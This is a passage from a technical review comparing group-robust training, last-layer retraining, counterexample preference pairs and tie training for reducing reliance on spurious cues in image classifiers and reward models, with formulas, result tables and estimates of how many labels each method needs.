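Doing the same for chatbot answers is harder. A developer can balance length by collecting as many pairs with a longer winner as with a shorter one, and *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists length-balanced preference data among the existing remedies. But this only makes winners and losers equally long on average. In the earlier example, accurate answers tended to be longer, so a model trained on such pairs would penalise long answers. Balancing works in Waterbirds because it removes the correlation between the background and the type of bird. The equivalent for text is to balance length among answers of equal quality, which requires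 a measure of quality.

### Where the pressure stops

The linear formula describes small margins, but large networks usually train until their margins are large. Suppose a network scores waterbirds 6 points above landbirds and water backgrounds 2 points above land. It ranks the counterexample pairs correctly, with a margin of 4, so each pair pushes against the background cue with a strength of only $\sigma(-4)$, or 0.018. Two images of the same bird on different backgrounds have a margin of 2, so labeling them a tie pushes against the cue with an average strength of 0.38, about 21 times as much.

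Balancing and group DRO have the same weakness here as counterexample pairs, because once a network fits every group, little error remains to correct. This is why Sagawa and colleagues needed a strong penalty or early stopping. Training on a tie keeps adjusting the network until the two scores are equal, however well the network already separates the birds.

The methods also differ in what people have to provide:

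| Method | What people supply | Must someone name the cue? | Where the pressure stops | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing and group DRO | A group label for every training and validation example | Yes | Fades once the model fits every group | Fixed classes |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set with group labels | Yes | Fades once the new layer fits that set | Fixed classes, if the network already recognises the core feature |
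| Just Train Twice and automatic feature reweighting | Class labels, and group labels for validation | For validation | Fades once the model fits the examples it used to get wrong | Fixed classes |
| Counterexample pairs | Comparisons in which the better response has less of the cue | Usually, in order to find the pairs | Fades as margins grow, but does not stop when the cue's weight reaches zero | Open-ended text, or classes recast as comparisons |
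| Ties | Equally good responses that differ in the cue | Only if someone makes the pairs by editing the cue | When the two scores are equal | Open-ended text, or images that someone can edit |

Group-robust training can also be applied to text that is sorted into fixed classes. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 70.0% for group DRO and 72.0% for reweighting. Open-ended answers have no classes to combine with the spurious cue to form groups, so a developer has to define groups of comparisons instead.

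### Reversing the pairs that differ only in style

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) apply a form of balancing to preference data while training a language model to recall facts from new documents. The chosen response in each pair is a reference answer, and the rejected one is the model's own. About two thirds of the model's answers agreed with the reference on the facts and differed only in style, such as length and wording. Ordinary DPO makes these correct answers less likely, along with the wrong ones.

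Their method uses a second language model to find the pairs that differ only in style, and then reverses the label on those pairs. If $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, each style-only pair gets a weight of 2/3, so the pushes on style cancel: $2 - 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$. In the experiments, ordinary DPO did not improve the model's accuracy, but the reversed pairs did.

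The cancellation holds only at the start of training. Suppose, in the linear model, that the response in the reference style scores one unit higher on both accuracy and style in the factual pairs, and one unit higher on style alone in the other pairs. If training ran until it settled, the reversed labels would give accuracy a weight of 2 and style a weight of −1, so the model would penalize the reference style. Random labels on the style-only pairs, as in tie training, give accuracy and style equal weight at the first step, but training settles at 1 for accuracy and zero for style. Reversal therefore suits short training runs, and Yamamoto and Kawahara deliberately keep the model close to its starting point.

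### When the groups are people

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, put the worst-group objective of group DRO directly into preference training. With $D_g$ for the comparisons from group $g$, they look for the policy

$$\min_\pi \max_g\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi; D_g)$$

As in group DRO, groups with high losses gain weight during training. The groups in the main experiment were survey respondents from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, who answered multiple-choice questions on topics such as politics and religion. For each question, the most popular answer in a country was the winner and a randomly chosen other answer was the loser.

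Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. The worst-group version had lower loss and higher accuracy on its worst group than ordinary IPO, and the losses of the five countries were closer together. In simulations with two groups that differed in both size and difficulty, it also did better than weighting each group by the inverse of its size. They expect little benefit when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and warn that average performance may fall.

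This method addresses a different problem from spurious cues. People in different countries prefer different answers, and the prompt names the group so that the model can adjust its answer. In Waterbirds, the right answer doesn't depend on the background.

A developer could adapt the method by defining the groups by a cue, with one group of comparisons in which the longer answer wins and another in which the shorter one wins. But equal losses would not guarantee that the model ignored length. Suppose that winners lead by 1 in accuracy when they are a unit longer, and by only 0.5 when they are a unit shorter. Equal margins require

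$$w_a + w_l = 0.5\,w_a - w_l, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w_l = -\tfrac{1}{4}w_a$$

The model would penalise length simply because the pairs with a shorter winner are harder. Tied pairs don't have this problem, since their responses are equal in quality.

Comparisons can also be combined with information about where the data came from. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested whether models could pick the odd one out of five foods. If the other four foods in training are always fruit, the rule "not a fruit" is always right. Reward models trained only on such comparisons often did no better on new categories than the 20% expected from guessing. The paper's method, which also used unlabelled examples from the new category, learned the correct rule.

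### Preference training on contaminated data

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares two preference methods, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good responses without showing it bad ones. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each response, rather than a comparison between responses.

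They built nine training datasets and planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of each. The pattern might be that correct answers to questions about a document contain a date, or that correct answers to arithmetic problems lie between 1 and 5. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, 162 in all. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three sizes, first with the pattern in 10% of the data and then with it in 90%.

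| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Arithmetic: certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Documents: certain words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents: a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: answer late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
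| Documents: "no answer" always chosen | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: tiny vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |
| Instructions: sentence limit, special last word | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 0.1% → 0.2% |
| Instructions: banned word, special last word | 0.0% → 0.0% | 11.9% → 13.3% | 0.2% → 0.6% |

The preference methods did better than supervised fine-tuning in arithmetic but worse on most document questions, often scoring 30–34% where supervised fine-tuning scored about 40–48%. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that learning to reproduce a whole answer makes a model pay more attention to the document. Two of the instruction tasks were so hard for every method that we can learn little about robustness from them.

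DPO was the most stable method, never losing more than about 3 points as contamination rose. Supervised fine-tuning lost 36 points when the chosen answer was nearly always "no answer", as expected of a method that imitates the chosen answers. But supervised fine-tuning also made three passes over the data, compared with one for DPO, and used a learning rate nearly seven times as high. DPO may have been stable largely because it changed the models less. Its scores on document questions stayed near 30% whatever the planted pattern, which fits this explanation, but the researchers do not report the original models' scores, which are needed to test it.

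The experiment also differs from the remedies in this comparison because the models got no feedback against the cue. The planted pattern favoured the chosen response in every contaminated pair, and the data included no counterexample pairs or ties to correct it. None of the methods was group-robust. The tests measured accuracy on a wider range of questions rather than reliance on the cue, so a model that added a needless date to a correct answer could still score full marks.

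Spurious cues can also enter preference data without anyone planting them. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* compares pairs written by just two models with pairs from a larger pool, keeping the prompts and the difference in quality the same. The trained models' accuracy at ranking the responses differed by about 27% between the two settings, which suggests they learned cues to which model wrote a response.

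### Image models misled by writing

Preference training can work on image classifiers too. CLIP, which matches images to captions, may label a photograph of a dog as a cat if the word "cat" is written on the photograph. Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization*, treated the image as the prompt and the captions as the responses. They trained the model to prefer the caption that described the object over the one that matched the writing. A second loss, computed on clean images, kept the model close to the original CLIP.

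Across eight datasets of images with misleading writing, average accuracy rose from 31.3% for the original CLIP to 49.0% with DPO, 51.1% with IPO and 51.7% with KTO. The best of three earlier defences reached 46.3%. The researchers did not test group DRO or balancing.

In every training pair, the preferred answer contradicted the writing in the image, so a model could also do well by learning to avoid whatever word appeared there. That rule would fail on a photograph of a dog labelled "dog". Testing the model on the same photograph with correct writing, wrong writing and no writing would show whether it had learned to ignore the text or to avoid the written word.

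In another experiment, the researchers deliberately overcorrected CLIP. They trained it to prefer captions with the right activity but the wrong gender, such as "The woman is working" for a photograph of a man, until its gender predictions were reversed. Because they had confined the change to one linear layer, they could scale it down without further training. At an intermediate setting, the model chose male and female captions about equally often, while its accuracy on the activity stayed stable. Developers can therefore use counterexample pairs without finding the right share of them in advance, although they need to measure the cue's effect to decide how far to scale the change down.

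*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that misleading text in images remains a problem for newer systems that use CLIP to process them. Its method reduces the problem without any training, by intervening on the parts of the network responsible.

### The missing direct comparison

CLIP would also be a convenient model for comparing the two families on Waterbirds. *PRISM* (2025), a paper on image-text models and not the reward-model method of the same name, reports that an untuned CLIP averages 89.3% on Waterbirds but only 36.4% on its worst group. A researcher could train one copy with group DRO and another with DPO on ties and counterexample pairs, using the same number of human judgements for each, and test both on the same birds against different backgrounds. No published study appears to have done this, so claims that one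 family is better rest on theory and on separate experiments.

The nearest work is by Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, who train classifiers with pairs that amount to ties, such as the same bird on land and on water. They do not use preference training. For each image, they calculate how much every feature contributes to the score of every class and put these contributions in a matrix $R$. With $R_i$ and $R_i'$ for the two images in pair $i$, one part of the loss is

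$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i} \lVert R_i - R_i' \rVert_F$$

where $|I|$ is the number of pairs in the batch and the bars measure the distance between the matrices. This is stricter than a tie, which requires only that the total scores match and so lets two background features cancel out. A second part of the loss keeps images of different classes apart, because a network could otherwise satisfy the first part by treating every image alike.

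Each training step first corrects the network using these pairs and then updates it on the ordinary labelled images. If the network assigns different classes to the two images in too many pairs, the method shrinks the ordinary update so that the correction dominates.

Surner and colleagues report that preference training with ties between edited images works on Waterbirds-100, a version of the dataset in which every training image shows the usual pairing of bird and background. Group-robust training has no exceptions to emphasise there, but the edited pairs supply the missing combinations. A developer who can edit the cue therefore gains most from ties when the training data contains no exceptions to it.

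## How much targeted feedback is needed?

Adding ordinary comparisons does not stop a model from relying on a cue, so the relevant quantity is the amount of feedback aimed at the cue itself. Published figures range from 20 labels to more than 180,000. Much of this spread arises because researchers counted different things.

### Group labels on a fraction of the data

Group DRO is among the methods that need the most labels. On CelebA, it needs gender labels for all 162,770 training images and for the 19,867 validation images used to choose its settings, 182,637 labels in total.

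Last-layer retraining needs far fewer images. Kirichenko and colleagues keep every validation image from the smallest group and cut the other groups to the same size. The smallest of CelebA's four groups, blond men, has 182 validation images, so the balanced set has 4 × 182 = 728 images. Waterbirds also has four groups, and the smallest have 133 validation images each, so its balanced set has 532.

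Assembling these balanced sets means looking at many more images than the sets contain. A person who labelled CelebA's validation images in random order would find one blond man in every 109 images. If hair colour is already recorded, they can skip everyone who isn't blond, and about one in 17 of the remaining images will show a blond man. Kirichenko and colleagues also average over ten random subsets, which uses more labelled images than any one subset contains.

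The groups do not have to be perfectly balanced. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) started with balanced sets and gradually replaced worst-group examples with others from the same class. Across Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the first quarter of the worst-group examples produced an average of 67% of the full improvement over ordinary training. On CelebA, a quarter is 23 images of blond men. Part of the improvement came from balancing the classes, which needs no group labels.

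Another way to save labels is to have a model supply most of them. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a small classifier to recognise the cue, such as a water background, from a few labelled images. They then run it on the whole training set. For each image $i$ and group $g$, this gives an estimated probability $p_{ig}$ that the image belongs to the group, and training minimises

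$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i p_{ig}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i p_{ig}$$

This is the group DRO objective with fractional membership. A waterbird on a shoreline might count 0.7 towards the waterbirds on water and 0.3 towards the waterbirds on land. The table shows how worst-group accuracy changed as Ghosal and Li reduced the share of validation images with group labels.

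| Validation images with group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| 5% | 89.2% | 89.4% |

Five per cent is about 60 images for Waterbirds and 988 for CelebA. Group DRO, using all 182,637 labels, scored 88.7% on CelebA in the same comparison.

So few labels are enough because the classifier has to learn only the cue. The dataset already gives each bird's class, so any picture of a lake helps the classifier identify both waterbirds on water and landbirds on water. Models tend to pick up spurious cues because the cues are easy to learn, which also makes them easy to label automatically. A cue that is hard to recognise, such as agreement with a user's false belief, would probably need more labels.

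### Asking for labels where two models disagree

Someone has to know the cue to provide group labels. LaBonte and colleagues propose a method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), that asks people only for ordinary class labels and chooses which images to ask about. The best version overall works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and save a copy from early in training.
2. Run both networks on held-out images that have no labels.
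3. Pick the images on which their predicted probabilities differ most, and ask a person for the class of each.
4. Adjust the last layer on these images, drawing equally from each class.

Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so the early copy and the finished network often disagree about exceptions to the cue. Unlike Just Train Twice, the method does not assume that the early copy relies on the cue more. That assumption did not hold on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell as training went on.

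The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last row is the researchers' own version of last-layer retraining with group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| SELF with randomly chosen examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF with disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
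| Last-layer retraining with balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

SELF comes close to the results in the last row with less than 3% of the held-out class labels, and with as few as 20 labels. The same percentage can mean very different amounts of work, because the held-out sets range from 600 images for Waterbirds to 41,231 sentence pairs for MultiNLI. Three per cent of the MultiNLI set would be about 1,240 labels.

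Choosing the examples by disagreement clearly helped only on MultiNLI. Random examples did slightly better on CivilComments and two to four points worse on the image datasets, though the CelebA results varied much more from run to run.

The count of 20 also leaves out the group labels in a separate validation set, which the researchers used to choose the method's settings. They report that 1% of those labels was enough. The count also leaves out the class labels that the first network needed for every training example.

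Some improvement is possible without any extra labels. LaBonte and colleagues trained a model on most of the training data, then refitted its last layer on the small part they had held out, balancing the classes both times. Compared with ordinary class-balanced training on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments, from 66.3% to 73.0% on CelebA and from 72.6% to 77.4% on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell from 67.4% to 63.0% on MultiNLI, possibly because holding out data left too little for the first stage.

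A different mix of groups cannot explain the gains, since the held-out data has the same mix as the rest. The gains may instead depend on refitting with images the network has not memorised, because refitting on images it had already trained on brought almost no improvement.

### How many ties the theory calls for

For preference training, Moya and colleagues derive a limit on how much weight a cue can keep after tie training. As before, $\alpha$ is the share of strict pairs in the training data. Let $k$ be the average squared difference in the cue between tied responses, divided by the same average for strict pairs. Their Corollary 6.3 then says that

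$$\frac{\text{weight on the cue with ties}}{\text{weight on the cue without ties}} \le \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)k}$$

To be sure of shrinking the weight to a fraction $r$ of its old value, a developer can set the right-hand side equal to $r$ and solve for the number of ties:

$$\frac{\text{number of ties}}{\text{number of strict pairs}} = \frac{1-r}{r\,k}$$

The table works this out for a dataset with 5,000 strict pairs.

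| Weight left on the cue | Share of ties if $k=1$ | Number of ties | Share of ties if $k=5$ | Number of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 50% | 5,000 | 17% | 1,000 |
| One third | 67% | 10,000 | 29% | 2,000 |
| One tenth | 90% | 45,000 | 64% | 9,000 |

When $k$ is 5, tied responses typically differ in the cue about 2.2 times as much as strict pairs do. If the two answers in a typical strict pair differ by 100 words, the tied answers would need to differ by about 220. Doubling the difference within each tie cuts the number of ties needed to a quarter when margins are small. When margins are large, the push from each tie grows only in proportion to the difference, so doubling the difference saves less.

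The formula relies on the straight-line approximation for small margins. It also assumes that all the cues vary by the same amount and independently of one another, in both the strict pairs and the ties. Ties that change length but never headings would violate this assumption. The formula gives an upper limit on the cue's remaining weight, and ties reduce the weight below that limit when the cue is correlated with quality. In the earlier two-feature example, where 25% of the pairs were ties and $k$ was 1, the limit is 75% of the original weight, but the weight fell to 66%.

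The formula depends on the share of ties, so the number of ties needed grows with the dataset. At $k=5$, halving a cue's weight takes 1,000 ties if there are 5,000 strict pairs, and 200,000 ties if there are a million. Last-layer retraining doesn't have this problem, because it fits the new layer to the balanced set alone.

A developer could collect fewer ties by repeating the ones already available. In the linear model, entering one tie five times has the same effect as entering five ties with the same difference. But a large network might memorise the repeated pairs instead of learning to ignore the cue, and a small set may not cover every form that the cue takes.

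### The measured effect of the first few hundred ties

In a linear model with five core features and five cues, Moya and colleagues varied the share of ties from zero to 50% at $k=5$, and the weights on the cues followed the formula. Under the formula, the cues keep up to 64% of their original weight at 10% ties and 17% at 50% ties.

They also varied the share of ties for the language model that chose between hotels. Without ties, its accuracy with reversed cues was 64.1%. Accuracy rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10% of the data (about 560 pairs) and reached 86.4% when they made up 50% (5,000 pairs), so the first 560 ties produced about half of the total improvement. Results also became more consistent, with the standard deviation across five runs falling from 2.9 points to 0.9.

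The shape of this curve matches the theory, which also predicts that the first ties have the largest effect. But the curve cannot confirm the formula's numbers, because accuracy is not proportional to the weight a model puts on a cue, and nobody can read that weight directly from a language model.

### Choosing which ties to use

A tie between two responses that the model already scores equally teaches it nothing. The follow-up paper by Moya and colleagues, *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore ranks ties by how much each should reduce reliance on the cues. They measure reliance by $E$, the average squared amount that the cues contribute to the gap between two scores. For a tie $j$ with cue difference $d_j$ and margin $m_j$, the predicted reduction, or influence, is

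$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\left\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \right\rangle$$

Here $N$ is the number of strict pairs, $\nabla_s E$ is the direction in the cue weights that raises reliance fastest, and $K_s$ describes how strongly the strict pairs hold those weights in place. The tanh factor measures how hard the tie pushes the weights. The term in angle brackets shows whether the push goes in a useful direction, and can make the influence negative. When the researchers added ties one at a time to a linear model's training data and refitted the model, the formula correctly predicted whether reliance would rise or fall in 99.8% of cases.

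For small changes, choosing the ties with the largest influence is the best possible selection. But calculating influence for a language model is expensive, since it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of $K_s$. A simpler rule ranks ties by the absolute size of the margin, which takes only a scoring run. If the cue differences follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the strict pairs, the expected influence of a tie is proportional to

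$$m_j \tanh\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)$$

By this measure, a tie with a margin of 2 is worth about 3.3 ties with a margin of 1.

Moya and colleagues tested choosing ties by margin on a linear model, a neural network, a new version of the hotel task and a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the better response was always the safe one, and it usually contained more blue diamonds than the unsafe one. Each tie paired a safe response with the same text without its diamonds. The language model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table shows how many randomly chosen ties were needed to match the accuracy reached with ties chosen by margin, when the cues were reversed.

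| Task | Strict pairs | Ties available | Ties chosen by margin | Random ties needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | About 300 |
| Neural network | 5,000 | 2,000 | 500 | More than 1,500 |
| Hotels | 5,000 | 2,000 | 300 | More than 750 |
| Emojis | 5,000 | 2,000 | 500 | More than 750 |

With 500 ties, choosing them by margin gave 92.1% accuracy on hotels with reversed cues, compared with 74.6% for random choice, and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 59.3%. High accuracy on reversed cues could also mean that the model had started to prefer the opposite of the cue. The researchers checked for this with cues unrelated to quality, where a bias in either direction lowers accuracy. Selection helped there too, with 92.9% against 85.7% on hotels and 81.3% against 77.5% on emojis. The margin rule, which takes little compute, did about as well as influence on most tasks and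 better on emojis.

The number of ties needed also depends on the model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct relied more heavily on the hotel cues than Llama did. Before any ties, its accuracy on reversed cues was 12.7%, compared with 30.5% for Llama. With all 2,000 ties, Qwen reached about 82% and Llama about 95%. The Qwen result comes from a single run.

Developers would rather train a finished model further on ties than retrain it from the start. With 100 ties, further training gave higher accuracy on hotels than retraining (67.3% against 55.9%), but with 2,000 ties it gave much lower accuracy (80.2% against 95.3%). The finished model also remained sensitive to the cues, because further training improved its accuracy but widened the gap between its scores for hotels that differed only in irrelevant details.

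### Selection and human effort

In these experiments, selection reduced the number of training examples needed but not the number of human judgements, because software had made all 2,000 ties. If people had to confirm that the responses in each tie were equally good, selection could also reduce their work, because a developer could rank the candidates first and have people check only the top few hundred.

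That check would be important because real candidates will include some false ties, in which one response is better. A good model correctly gives these pairs large margins, so ranking by margin moves them to the top. Suppose 40 of 2,000 candidates are false ties with large margins. They make up 2% of the pool, but if all 40 reach the top 300, they make up 13% of the selected ties. Training on them teaches the model to ignore real differences in quality.

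Ranking by margin also differs from the usual way of choosing comparisons for people to judge. Moya and colleagues note that active preference learning, in which an algorithm picks the comparisons, usually aims to reduce annotation costs or uncertainty. An algorithm that seeks uncertainty will favour pairs with margins near zero, where a tie has almost no effect on the model. If the model confidently scores longer answers higher, the algorithm will rarely pair a long answer with a short one, although a tie between them is the feedback the model needs. Selecting pairs on which two models disagree, as in SELF, can reveal some confident mistakes, but not those that both models share.

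### Why the counts are hard to compare

The table puts some of the counts together with what they leave out.

| Method and task | What one unit is | Units | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, CelebA | The gender of the person in one image | 182,637 | A class label for every image |
| Probabilistic group DRO, CelebA | The gender of the person in one image | 988 | A class label for every image |
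| SELF, cheapest case | The class of one example | 20 | Class labels for training, group labels for tuning |
| Tie training, hotels | One pair of equally good responses | About 560 | 5,000 strict pairs |
| Ties chosen by margin, hotels | One pair of equally good responses | 300 | 5,000 strict pairs and 1,700 other candidate ties |

Collecting 20 class labels could take more or less work than collecting 300 ties, because anyone can see whether a bird is in front of water, but it takes an attorney to decide whether two legal answers are equally good. The results also measure different things. Group-robust methods were tested for worst-group accuracy on natural or edited images, while ties were tested for accuracy after the researchers reversed a cue they had planted. A fair comparison would use the same task, model and target accuracy, and record how long people spent on each kind of feedback.

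The hotel and emoji ties also took far less human judgement than comparing 2,000 pairs would have. The researchers decided that seven details of a hotel were irrelevant, and a program swapped those details between profiles. For emojis, one decision was enough. It makes sense here to count one judgement per cue, because adding another thousand ties takes only computing time.

The same could work for images. CLIP could in principle label backgrounds from a phrase like "a bird in front of water", so a person would have to name the cue but not label any images. Someone would still need to check the labels, since CLIP makes mistakes.

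The number of training pairs that one human judgment can produce depends on how easily software can change or detect the cue. If someone decides that emojis don't matter, a program can delete them without changing the rest of the answer. Deciding that agreement with the user shouldn't matter is just as quick, but building a tie (a pair labeled equally good) then requires two answers that differ in agreement and are equally correct. If the question has only one right answer, no such pair exists, and someone who knows the answer has to supply a strict pair, in which one answer is labeled better.

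## Do the fixes reach cues that nobody noticed?

In the hotel and emoji experiments, the researchers knew which cues to vary because they had planted them. Developers of a real chatbot have no list of cues to vary, so it matters how far a fix extends beyond its training examples. A fix may stop a model from relying on a named cue, such as length, only on inputs like those in training. Or it may work on that cue in new settings, such as long tasks after training on short chats. The most useful fix would weaken cues that nobody has named.

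Most of the results so far are for known cues on familiar kinds of input. A fix can work in those cases and still make the model rely more on another cue.

### Removing one cue can strengthen another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious cues instead of one. Each image shows a car on a background, with another object beside it. The task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan or hatchback, or country, such as a truck or van. The backgrounds and objects are also urban (alleys, stop signs) or country (forest roads, cows). In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of images.

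The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks with group DRO, using labels for one cue or for both. The table shows their results converted to test accuracy. The last column is the equally weighted average over all four combinations of cues, including the one in which both match the car.

| Training | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
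| Ordinary | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% | 74.1% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% | 74.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% | 74.5% |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% | 84.1% |

Background labels raised accuracy by about 10 points on images where only the background was misleading, but lowered it by 17 points on images where only the object was misleading. Average accuracy hardly changed. Giving more weight to images whose background doesn't match the car makes the background a poor predictor, but the object still matches the car 95% of the time, so the network can use the object instead.

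Other methods that used labels for a single cue had the same side effect to different degrees. Subsampling by object lowered accuracy to 32.9% where only the background was misleading, and the average to about 64%, well below ordinary training. Last-layer retraining produced smaller gains and losses. With background labels, it reduced the accuracy lost to a misleading background from 14.6 points to 9.8, but the loss from a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 13.6. All of these methods improved accuracy on images where both cues were misleading.

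Methods that infer the groups from a model's errors don't need to be told what the cue is, but they still corrected one cue at a time. Which cue Just Train Twice corrected depended on when its first model stopped training. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were around 71%. When the method used errors from the first pass, the accuracy lost to a misleading background fell from 15.3 points to 8.1, but the accuracy lost to a misleading object rose from 11.2 to 13.3. When it used errors from the second pass, the loss from the object fell to 5.3 points, but the loss from the background rose to 23.3.

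### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also discovered a cue that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, a popular image classification benchmark, many training photographs in the carton class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. By mapping which parts of an image affected a ResNet-50's predictions, the researchers found that it relied on the watermark to recognise cartons.

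They then put a similar watermark on every test image. The network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. For example, it classified a watermarked goldfish as a carton. CLIP, which was trained on far more images, lost only about 4 points overall, but its accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points. One of the web collections used to train CLIP models also contains watermarked cartons. Larger training sets reduced reliance on the watermark but didn't eliminate it, at least in models from 2022 and earlier.

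The researchers also tested whether fixing one ImageNet cue strengthened others. Training on images repainted in different artistic styles made networks less dependent on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three photographs. Across all classes, the harm from the watermark grew by only half a point. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence that fixing one cue can strengthen another.

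As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble. Software first makes edited copies of the training images, with a different kind of edit for each known cue. The network then learns a separate last layer for each kind of edit $d$, including no edit. Another layer estimates which kind of edit a new image resembles, and this estimate determines how much each last layer's score $s_d$ counts:

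$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, s_d(y \mid x)$$

Separate layers help because one edit can interfere with another. For example, repainting an image can make its watermark stand out more. On UrbanCars, the method reached 90.8% accuracy on images where both cues were misleading, and on ImageNet it reduced reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds at the same time.

This fix doesn't need a label for each image, but someone has to name every cue and write software to alter it. Li and colleagues note that removing unknown cues without assumptions is theoretically impossible. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' proof that inputs and labels alone can't identify the core features.

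### When the visible gap is not the cue

A developer may notice that a model works badly for some group without knowing why. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that did better on one sex than the other. Balancing the training data by sex did not close the gap. Other researchers later found that chest drains and ECG wires, which the model associated with disease, appeared at different rates in images of men and women. When they balanced the test images by these objects, the model did equally well on both sexes.

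Alloula and colleagues reproduced this situation in four datasets. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was a pacemaker. Its presence or absence matched the diagnosis in 95% of images from one sex and 80% from the other. The effect of different groupings follows from these percentages:

- Balancing by sex and diagnosis changes nothing, because all four combinations are already equally common. The pacemaker still matches the diagnosis 87.5% of the time.
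- Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis raises the exceptions from 12.5% of the data to 50%, so the pacemaker no longer predicts the diagnosis overall. It still does within each sex, matching 73% of the time in one and 36% in the other.
- Balancing by all three variables removes the link within each sex too.

The researchers trained 306 models with four methods and up to 15 ways of forming the groups. Some groupings did much better than ordinary training, while others did worse than no mitigation. The researchers explain the differences by how closely reweighting the groups can make the biased training data resemble the unbiased test data. Sometimes the best way to close a gap between two groups was to train with different groups.

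The same mistake is possible with preference data. Suppose a reward model does badly on medical questions because the better medical answers in its data tend to be longer. A developer might collect more medical comparisons, but these won't fix the problem if the better answers in them also tend to be longer.

### Can ties weaken a cue that nobody named?

Moya and colleagues argue that tie training does not require anyone to identify the spurious features. The random labels penalise any preference between two tied responses, whatever feature causes it. This can weaken an unidentified cue only if the tied responses differ in that cue and whoever judged them equally good was right.

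The linear model gives an idea of how much such ties could achieve. Suppose annotators mark ties among ordinary responses, with no editing, and a cue has a correlation of $\rho$ with quality. Equally good responses will differ less in that cue than other pairs do. If the average squared difference is 1 in strict pairs, it is about $1-\rho^2$ in these natural ties. Putting this value into the earlier formula for the weight on a cue gives

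$$\tilde\theta^\star_{s,\text{mix}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\alpha\,(\mu_s - \rho\mu_c)}{\alpha(1-\rho^2) + (1-\alpha)(1-\rho^2)} = \alpha\,\tilde\theta^\star_s$$

where $\alpha$ is still the share of strict pairs. If 30% of the data are natural ties, the cue keeps 70% of its weight. With several cues, the algebra gives the same factor for each of them, whether or not anyone has named it. This requires small margins, correct judgements of equality, and cues that relate to quality and to one another in the same way in both kinds of pair.

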